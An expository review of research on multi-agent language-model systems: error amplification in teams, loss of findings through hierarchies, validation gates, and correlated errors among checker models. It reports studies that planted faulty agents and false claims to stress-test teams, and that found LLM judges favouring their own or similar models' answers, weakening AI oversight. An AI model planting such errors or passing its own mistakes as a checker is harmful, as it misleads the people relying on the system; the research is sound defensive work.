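Most teams had three workers. The independent workers' results were joined together with no comparison or vote. The orchestrator could assign work in up to five rounds, and the debating agents had three. A fifth arrangement, the hybrid, combined an orchestrator with messages between workers. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each team member had less computing to use than a single agent.

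The amplification factor for an arrangement of agents is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On financial analysis, single agents succeeded in 34.9% of tasks and teams with an orchestrator in 63.1%. The factor is 0.369/0.651, or 0.57, which means the orchestrator prevented about 43% of failures. On PlanCraft, where agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded in 56.8% of tasks and teams of independent workers in 17.0%. The factor is 0.830/0.432, or 1.92, so these teams failed nearly twice as often as single agents.

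The table shows the same calculation for all six benchmarks, using success rates averaged over the models.

| Task | Single agent's success | Failures with independent workers | Failures with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | × 0.69 | × 0.57 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | × 0.99 | × 1.10 |
| Web research | 31.8% | × 1.16 | × 1.00 |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | × 1.16 | × 1.03 |
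| Office tasks | 62.9% | × 1.19 | × 1.02 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | × 1.92 | × 1.66 |

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can assess its operations, while a single agent has to do all this in sequence and often stops too early. Crafting an object may take only three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. One team of agents had one member research the recipe and another check materials that every agent could already see, and the team used up its budget on messages about these tasks.

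Debate gave similar results to an orchestrator, with factors of 0.60 on financial tasks and 1.55 on crafting. It did slightly better than an orchestrator on office tasks and web research.

The study's most robust finding is that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, a team tends to add little or do harm. This resembles the base-rate effect in the arithmetic of repair. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in those rows mean little.

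### The seventeen-fold figure

The study's best-known number is that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. The 17.2 cannot mean seventeen times as many wrong results, because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks on average, so no team could fail even twice as often overall.

The number comes from execution traces, which are the records of what the agents wrote and did. Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in these traces to estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination between agents. Measured by failed tasks, they put amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates pooled over all six benchmarks imply still less:

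| Arrangement | Amplification estimated from traces | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Both measures rank independent workers last, but they rank the rest differently. The trace figure is also hard to interpret, because independent workers have the highest value for work caused by coordination failures even though they exchange no messages and the study records no such failures among them. In the study's statistical model, which accounted for the other features of a team, the trace figure on its own did not significantly predict success.

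The researchers' counts by type of error are more informative. Independent workers left out necessary information at a rate of 24.1%, within the single agents' range of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate fell to 8.3% with an orchestrator and 11.2% with debate. Calculation errors fell less, from between 20.9% and 24.1% to 18.3% in both arrangements. The hybrid had a higher calculation error rate, 26.4%, and in 12.4% of cases its agents misunderstood or interfered with each other.

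Teams whose agents checked each other's work made fewer factual errors but did not complete more tasks overall. The extra turns that checking required probably explain much of this. With the same budget, a single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a team with an orchestrator needed 28, and a hybrid team needed 44.

The effect of working independently also varies between models. In tests of three newer models on web research, independent workers did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%), but slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%). The researchers' formula had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations in the main study, but it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best with each of these three models.

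### Where teams go wrong

Success rates don't show why a team failed. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied this by having experts read the records of multi-agent runs. From 150 records they derived 14 types of failure in three groups, and the experts largely agreed on how to label them. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 runs from seven agent systems. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, counted how often each group appears in those labels:

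| Group | Examples | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disregards its task or role, repeats steps or loses the conversation history | 58.1% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent drifts away from the task, ignores another's input or starts the conversation over | 53.3% |
| Verification | The check of the result is inadequate | 55.2% |

About three-quarters of the runs had at least one failure, and many had several. Because the three groups of failures are about equally common, a developer who adds only a final check leaves many of the causes in place. Cemri and colleagues conclude that these failures need more sophisticated solutions. The runs used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the percentages may be quite different today.

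Some failures are typical of a particular arrangement of agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. When agents worked in a line, the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In a group whose members criticised each other, pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In a third group, meant to reach a consensus, the agents drifted towards the midpoint of their estimates. These single cases illustrate the risks but do not show how common they are.

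In the systems behind the 14 types, the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep their own records and act for different people or organisations. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but an agent may fail one party by doing the right thing for another. The furniture company would face this problem if its agent negotiated the delivery date with the city's agent.

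### Findings lost on the way up

In large tasks, an orchestrator's workers may have workers of their own. Rong He asks how many of the facts found at the bottom of such a hierarchy reach the final answer. In the model, an agent that summarises *b* items keeps each one with probability

C × b^(−δ)

C is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as the items become more numerous. Suppose *N* findings pass through *k* tiers, and every agent receives the same number of items. Each agent then handles N^(1/k) items, and each finding has to survive *k* summaries. Multiplying the *k* probabilities gives Cᵏ × N^(−δ), so the expected number of findings in the final answer is

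Cᵏ × N^(1−δ)

The second factor does not depend on the number of tiers. With more tiers, each group is smaller and loses less to crowding, but each finding goes through more groups, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each tier still multiplies the result by C, so adding tiers can only lose findings.

Each extra tier also needs a brief, the instruction that tells an agent what to look for. If agents understand a brief correctly with probability μ, each extra tier multiplies the result by C × μ.

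Rong He estimated the three constants from existing records of agents at work. In 600 research sessions, the more web sources an agent had already found, the less likely it was to use any one of them, which gave a δ of 0.34. In 550 searches that returned a single result, the agent referred to that result in its next turn 57.1% of the time, so C is 0.571. In the runs that Cemri and colleagues labelled, misalignment became more frequent as handoffs increased, which gave a μ of 0.939, meaning that about one brief in sixteen goes wrong. Together, these constants imply that a second tier keeps only 54% of what a single agent would have kept.

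The hierarchy's advantage is that it protects the top agent from errors. A worker's notes disappear when it finishes, but the top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so an error that gets into it stays there. If each item is wrong with probability ε, the top agent reads no errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

For 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, the formulas give these results:

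| Tiers | Items the top agent reads | Findings in the final answer | Chance that the top agent reads no error | Findings × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | about 5 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two tiers work best here. The best number of tiers rises very slowly with the size of the task, to three for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

The table probably overstates the protection. The model gives a summary of ten items the same chance of being wrong as a single item, although a worker can easily put a wrong item into its report. If every error in the items the workers keep reached the top, two tiers would have about a 59% chance of avoiding all errors, instead of 82%. The model also counts one wrong item as a complete failure, which Rong He acknowledges is too harsh.

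### Is a search result like a report?

The constant of 0.571 describes what an agent does with a search result, but the model applies it to reports between agents. There are several reasons to doubt that the same value holds for reports. An agent may ignore a search result because it is irrelevant, whereas a worker writes its report in answer to the orchestrator's request. The measurement also counted a result as kept only if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title, so it missed cases where the agent used the content without naming the source. Finally, a result that the agent passes over stays in its context and can still be useful ten turns later, but the orchestrator doesn't see a finding that a worker leaves out of its report.

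Rong He also notes that a whole report differs in kind from a single result, and that using one constant for every tier is an idealisation. The figure was higher for actual handoffs in Liu's text games, where 89% of correctly stated rules survived from one note to the next. With 0.89 in place of 0.571, a second tier would keep 84% of the findings instead of 54%. Two tiers would still be best in the example, so the recommendation is more dependable than the estimated loss.

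The constant for briefs is also uncertain. The number of handoffs varied enough to help estimate it in essentially only one of the agent systems, and the calculation counts a misunderstood brief as a complete failure, even though the worker may still return something useful.

The model also assumes a fixed number of findings. In the financial tasks that Kim and colleagues used, the team probably succeeded because several workers found more than a single agent could. Rong He allows for this in a calculation where the team and the single agent spend the same amount. Because long contexts are expensive, the team can look for more findings, and this gain outweighs the losses once there are about 403 findings or more. Most work is much smaller. In the coding sessions that Rong He analysed, agents received a median of 22 or 40 tool results, depending on the coding tool, and only 7.8% of the sessions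 used a helper agent.

### One unreliable agent

Even a well-chosen team may include an agent that makes many mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent unreliable in each of six existing systems based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without the other agents knowing. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or planted errors in its messages.

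Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in systems where the agents worked in a line, 10.5% where they talked as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher agent received the others' answers. The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to this agent, which saw several answers to the same subtask and could choose between them. In the lines, only the faulty agent wrote the code, so the later agents had no alternative version.

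The advantage may therefore come more from having a second answer than from having one agent in charge. An orchestrator that gives every worker a different part of the bid for the town hall doesn't get a second answer either. The comparison also slightly favours the hierarchies, because both of them handled all four types of task, while one of the lines and one of the groups of equals only wrote code. Faulty agents did the most damage on code, where performance fell by 22.6%, compared with only 4.7% on translation.

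Planted errors sometimes improved the result. In one case, an agent noticed a planted error in a short program and asked for a correction, and the revision also removed an older error that nobody had mentioned. In another case, however, the agents found a bug in a piece of code but accepted the same code when it included a false comment that the bug had been corrected.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the more vulnerable arrangements: adding a sentence to every agent's instructions saying that it may challenge what it receives, and adding an inspector that reads and corrects all messages. In a line of three agents that wrote code, accuracy was 76.2% without a faulty agent and 43.3% with one. Permission to challenge recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy to 70.7%. The inspector raised it to 74.4%, and both together to 75.0%. When no agent was faulty, permission to challenge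 lowered accuracy slightly, to 74.6%.

Accuracy also depended on which agent was faulty. The researchers tested this in two systems. Accuracy on code was 25.3% and 22.0% when the agent that assigned the work was faulty, and 29.3% and 26.8% when the agent that carried it out was faulty.

### How an early error becomes the shared view

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked one false claim in six widely used agent frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and recorded after each message how many agents relied on it. When the agents were arranged in a line, the claim spread one agent at a time. In teams with a central agent, it spread to all the workers as soon as the central agent accepted it. When all agents read each other's messages, it reached nearly all of them within three steps. In five of the six frameworks,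 every agent ended up relying on the claim, including agents whose role was to review the work.

The researchers describe this spread with a formula like those for infectious diseases. If each message from an agent that believes the claim convinces the reader with probability β, then *m* such messages convince it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

For teams in which everyone talks to everyone, the best fit to the data was a β of 0.37, meaning that one message convinces an agent 37% of the time and three messages do so 75% of the time. This is false corroboration, since all three messages trace back to the same notice. The formula also includes a rate at which agents drop the claim, but the fitted values were only 0 to 2.5% per round, so agents hardly ever corrected the error.

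In teams with a central agent, a false claim that started with that agent reached all the agents, whereas one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Even so, the strongest model doesn't always belong at the centre. An orchestrator can filter out a worker's error, but it can't supply a fact that none of the workers found. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did two to five percentage points better than the reverse.

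Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time because later work builds on them, but their evidence is limited. They found that an error had affected 1.0 rounds of work before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. A later correction will nearly always find more affected work, so these numbers measure how much there is to redo, not whether the agents resist the correction.

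How far an error spreads also depends on how it enters the system. In the first test, the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. A plain false claim placed in an ordinary message rarely reached the final result, but a claim made to look credible did so in most runs in five of the six frameworks. A hallucination in an agent's own report may be closer to the credible claim, because it is written in the same confident style as the rest of the report.

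### Tracking single claims

Xie and colleagues built a defence program that sits between the agents without changing their arrangement. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets matching claims through and returns contradictory ones, with the evidence, to the agent that wrote them. If the agent repeats a contradictory claim too often, the program removes it.

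The remaining claims are neither confirmed nor refuted. The fastest setting passes them on with a warning label, without adding them to the confirmed record. A middle setting checks those from central agents against outside evidence, and the strictest checks them all. The table compares these settings with three other methods, with results averaged over three frameworks and over plain and disguised false claims. The last column gives the average number of tokens per run that ended with a usable result free of the error.

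| Protection | Final result free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim tracking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim tracking, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim tracking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| A filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Rules for which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

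The last two methods kept the error out mainly by preventing the team from finishing its work. Switching the claim tracker from its fastest to its strictest setting nearly tripled token use but raised the share of usable results by only five percentage points. Results were also worse than average in one framework with a central agent, where even the strictest setting let a disguised claim through in almost a quarter of the runs.

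Detecting errors was not enough to stop them from spreading. When the researchers left detection running but switched off the part that blocks and returns false claims, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, about the same as with no protection. This fits what Gong and colleagues found with warning labels.

The program got its outside evidence from a knowledge base the researchers had built for these tasks. The furniture company could build one with its prices and delivery times, and the program would then catch an agent that quotes €300 for a €400 desk. But nothing in the knowledge base would show that "fifty" was misheard.

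## Automated checks between stages

A *validation gate* is an automated check between two stages that passes an output, rejects it or returns it to the stage that produced it. Some gates are a few lines of ordinary software, and others are language models. The errors a gate can find depend mostly on what it can compare the output with.

### What each kind of gate can establish

The table applies five kinds of gate to the furniture company's offer, in which the quantity is wrong because the speech model misheard "fifteen".

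| Gate | What it establishes | An error it can catch | Verdict on the fifty desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The required fields are there and hold the right type of value | A missing total | Pass |
| Arithmetic | The numbers agree with each other | A total that includes tax when it should not | Pass, because 50 × €400 is €20,000 |
| Execution | Code runs and gives the results a test expects | A call to a function that does not exist | None, because an offer is not code |
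| Comparison with the source | The output agrees with earlier material | A delivery date that nobody mentioned | Pass against the transcript, but probably fail against the recording |
| Judgment by another model | A second model finds the output correct | A summary that misrepresents the request | Uncertain, even if the model can read about the fifteen employees |

The first three gates take little compute and always give the same result for the same output, but they only show that the output follows a rule. An arithmetic gate can also compare totals across documents, for example the quantity in the offer with the quantity reserved in the warehouse, but this helps only if the two figures do not come from the same summary.

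A program can check that every number in the offer also appears in the transcript. But as with quotations, judging whether the source supports a statement requires a person or another model, so it usually makes sense to run the simple programs first and use a model only on what passes them.

### The arithmetic of a gate

Three numbers determine how much a gate helps. The error rate *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong before the gate, the catch rate *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the gate rejects, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of right outputs that it rejects. The error rate among the outputs that pass is

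e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose a stage is wrong 10% of the time, and the check after it rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. Then 2% of all outputs are wrong and pass, and 85.5% are correct and pass. The check rejects the other 12.5%, and the error rate among the outputs that pass is 2.3%, down from 10%.

The same gate gives very different results at other stages:

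| Wrong before the gate | Wrong among passed outputs | Rejected | Correct outputs among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 86% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 42.5% | 6% |

Most of a check's alarms are false when the stage before it is very reliable. After a poor stage, nearly every alarm is correct, but about one in six of the outputs that pass the check is still wrong.

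Suppose a chain has four stages that are each wrong 10% of the time. Without gates, the chain succeeds in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases. If a gate checks every stage's output and the software repeats rejected work until an attempt passes, each stage delivers a correct output 97.7% of the time and the chain succeeds in 91% of cases. Each stage then runs 1.14 times on average.

With unlimited attempts, a stage's accuracy approaches the gate's *precision*, the share of passed outputs that are correct. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 144 pairings of small open models, one solving problems and the other checking the answers. The checker's precision minus the solver's accuracy predicted the actual improvement well when the solver had up to ten attempts, but less well when it had up to three.

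### Why a second attempt may not help

The 91% depends on each new attempt having the same 10% chance of being wrong as the first, which is rarely the case. Suppose instead that a stage is always right on 80% of calls and wrong half the time on the other 20%. Its average error rate is still 10%, but 17.4% of the difficult calls end in an error after repeated attempts, so the overall error rate falls to 3.5% instead of 2.3%.

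Real tasks can vary much more in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed data in which Llama-3-8B solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Retrying a stage is most harmful when the error is in its input. If the transcript contains "fifty" by mistake, every new offer will be for fifty desks. If a gate catches 80% of errors and its verdicts on separate attempts are independent, it has a 20% chance of passing a wrong offer on each attempt. The chance that it has passed one rises to 49% by the third attempt and 89% by the tenth. Software that retries until the gate passes an offer therefore lets through many of the errors that the gate initially caught.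 A developer can avoid this by limiting the number of attempts or by sending the work back to an earlier stage.

### One check at the end or several along the way

In theory, a single gate at the end of the four-stage chain would do almost as well as a gate after every stage. With the same catch and false-alarm rates, and a complete rerun whenever it rejects the result, it raises the chain's success rate from 66% to 90%. It needs fewer checks but more stage runs, an average of 5.8 in total compared with 4.6 when every stage has its own gate.

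However, an error may be harder to find at the end. If the final gate catches only half the errors, success falls to 78%. Singh and Pawar measured this effect in a chain that answers questions about company finances. One agent extracts figures from official filings, a second calculates changes and ratios, a third writes a report of 300 to 500 words, and a fourth reviews the report for internal consistency. The researchers planted 346 errors in the first agent's answers to 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

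Two methods then checked for errors at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the true figures, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
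| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the paper's illustration, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses that figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, and the third attributes the rise to supply problems. A checker given only the 8.3% has to reconstruct the calculation to find the wrong figure. Almost all the decline came in the calculating and writing stages, and the reviewer changed little.

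In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The final reports still contained 60.7% of the planted errors with no gates, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a gate after each of the first three agents. With these gates, the share of reports free of planted errors rose from about 20% to 69%.

The comparison favors the gates between stages, because they gave the next agent a corrected figure to use, whereas the final check could only flag an error. The final check's result was therefore bound to be close to the result with no check. A company that held back every flagged report would gain more from a final check than these figures suggest. All the gates also had reference values to compare with, which most chains lack. Because the researchers planted every error at the first stage, the gate after that stage had the best chance to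 find them. The later gates would have more errors to catch if some began in the calculations.

### Four figures for the errors that got through

The paper gives several figures for surviving errors, and they are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10.6% | The product of the three gates' "escape" rates |
| 16.2% | Planted errors still in the final report of the chain with gates |
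| 23.1% | Planted errors that none of the three gates flagged |
| 23.7% | Planted errors that neither detection method found in the final report of the first experiment, which had no gates |

The last figure comes from a different chain, built on GPT-4o-mini, so it need not match the others. It may also include errors that dropped out of the text. In the Gemini chain without gates, about 39% of the planted values were gone by the end, probably because the report left out many figures.

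The 10.6% is the product of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, the shares of errors that the first, second and third gates missed. Multiplying is valid only if each later rate is calculated from the errors that got past the earlier gates, but Singh and Pawar calculated every rate from all 346 errors. The first gate caught 75.4% of them and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later gates added only 1.5 percentage points and missed most of the errors that the first gate had missed.

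Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to changes in how the agents wrote numbers, such as "71.2B" for "$71.2 billion". That would also explain the overlap, since all three gates used the same matching program and would fail on the same notation.

Another reason the third gate's 89.3% escape rate is misleading is that it counts planted values that were no longer in the report as escapes. Only 24.6% of the planted values were still there when the gate checked it. The gate flagged 10.7% of all the errors, or a little over 40% of those still present. The rate therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a written report. In the first experiment, a similar program found 67.1% even in the reviewed report.

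The later gates may also have been more useful than the extra 1.5% implies. After the first gate, 70.2% of the planted values still appeared in the second agent's text, although the gate had flagged 75.4%. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate. Repeating the warning may have helped when an agent had ignored the first one. The evidence supports checking numbers as soon as a model extracts them, but it doesn't show that one early gate is enough.

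### Two checkers that miss the same errors

When there are no reference values, a developer can have a second model check the first. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, some of whom manually use one AI to check the facts of another. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of the leaders surveyed, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading.

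How much a second check adds depends on whether it finds errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers miss an error with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that checkers with equal miss rates always miss the same errors. According to a standard formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to language models, both miss it with probability

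m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

The first part is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. The next table adds a second checker to the earlier example, in which the stage is wrong 10% of the time. Each checker misses 20% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. An output passes only if both checkers accept it. The correlation is the same for misses and false alarms.

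| Checkers | Errors missed | Wrong among passed outputs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 4% | 0.5% | 18.4% |
| Two, correlation 0.3 | 8.8% | 1.1% | 16.6% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

A correlation of 0.3 between two checkers' misses can more than double the errors that get past both. Singh and Pawar's data include a pair of models with about this correlation. They also had other models look for the 346 planted errors in the first agent's output, without giving them the true figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. Both models missed the same 45 errors, compared with about 23 if their misses had been independent. Qwen3.5, the best single model, also missed 45, so it did as well alone as the two weaker models did together. The best pair, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek, missed 25. These counts don't include false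 alarms.

The models all had trouble with altered dollar amounts. They caught only 49% to 86% of these, compared with 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, many of which looked implausible. A slightly wrong cost figure for a large company looks as reasonable as the right one to a model from any vendor.

### How alike the errors of different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors,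 even when they came from different companies.

The researchers then used the best model from each company to judge the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same error as a model marks its wrong answer as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer differs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. It compared 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy. This trend is a problem for anyone who relies on models as checkers, because a capable model's errors are also the hardest for people to spot.

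Some of the measured correlation may come from faulty scoring, because a wrong answer key makes several good models appear to fail together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies on 41 questions. The average correlation between their results was 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 after a provisional review. The share of failed questions on which at least four of the six models were wrong dropped from 47% to 14%. The paper concludes that failures are correlated but does not present either the original or the reviewed figures as the true size of the effect.

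### Does a model favour its own work?

If models favour their own output, a developer should never use the same model as writer and checker. Early studies found such a preference, but a model acting as judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by repeating four earlier studies with a control. They replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge picked that answer just as often, its original choice was due to the question's difficulty rather than a preference for its own output.

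On average, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and in roughly half the tests the remainder was no longer statistically significant. Some models still clearly preferred their own answers. On one set of everyday requests, Gemma-2-9B was 23 percentage points more likely to choose an inferior answer when that answer was its own.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. The effect was about the same for answers from the judge's model family, and slightly smaller when the judges could see the names. Hiding the names therefore does not fix this bias, because the judge seems to respond to the answer itself.

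Goel and colleagues extend this to models from different companies. In their test of 9 judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, the larger Qwen2.5 model rated the smaller one's answers 71% correct and those of Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. In a chain, a checker that makes the same mistakes as the writer will pass those mistakes, whether or not it favors the writer.

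### The case for a checker from another vendor

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, comparing models that checked their own solutions with models that checked solutions from the same family or from other families. Checking across families improved results most, and self-checking improved them least. More accurate models were more likely to accept a wrong solution from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept one from another family. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic.

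The self-checks may be weak partly because newer models already check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves few errors that the same model could catch in a second check. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for older Llama and Qwen models.

A test with errors planted in longer documents gave a similar but weaker result. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 documents, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, found, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's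 ability and not from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small outside model, did no better than Opus 4.6. Song also lacked the raw outputs of the same-model reviews and could not fully verify the records of them.

Two other studies found that checkers from different vendors disagree a good deal:

- In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents' work met given criteria. The average overlap between the models' errors was 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. The study describes GPT-5.4 as strict on code, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements.
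- *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score database queries by GPT-4o-mini. The two judges were about equally good at telling right from wrong queries, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.43.

Two checkers' errors can overlap little and still be related. If each checker is wrong on 20% of items and their errors are unrelated, the errors they share make up 11% of all the errors that either makes. An overlap of 16% or 21% could therefore be higher than chance alone would produce. But an overlap that low still leaves many errors that only one checker makes, which a second checker can catch.

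### Why the vendor matters less than expected

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They used 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activations in two ways. With the first method, the correlation between the two models' errors fell from 0.36 for pairs from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second method, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

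The formula explains the small effect. For two checkers that each miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared misses only from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each misses 10%, shared misses fall to 4.2% even with the correlation at 0.36. Replacing a checker with a better one from the same family can therefore help more than replacing it with one from another family that is only as good as the original. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in the study, so a developer learns more by testing a particular pair than by looking at who made the models.

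The researchers also developed a test that works without knowing the right answers. It asks each checker about a claim and its opposite, such as "The customer wants more than thirty desks" and "The customer wants thirty desks or fewer". A checker that accepts both has accepted a false claim, so two checkers that both do this share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' general tendency to say yes, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset and conditions. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test cannot distinguish from agreement on the truth.

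The furniture company's checkers would fall into that second group, since both would find fifty desks in the transcript and reject any other number. A second speech model run on the recording would be more useful than more language models.

### More judges, little more information

A panel of judges runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

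k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel's nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges, where 0.39 is φ, the correlation between judges. Adding more similar judges would keep this number below 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

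Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included pairs that people disagreed on, so some of these errors are debatable. A developer also needs examples with known answers to know in advance which judge is best. Still, when nine models all agree, their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

Adding judges can even make a gate less precise, meaning that a smaller share of the outputs it accepts are right. Suppose half of a stage's outputs are right, and each judge accepts a right output 95% of the time. A third of the wrong outputs look convincing, and each judge accepts those 75% of the time and always rejects the rest. With one judge, 79.2% of the accepted outputs are right. With a majority vote of three, the figure falls to 77.9%, because the vote raises the acceptance rate from 75% to 84% for convincing wrong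 outputs but only from 95% to 99% for right ones. Iyengar proved that precision falls whenever voting increases the acceptance of wrong outputs by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real judges met this condition on one set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

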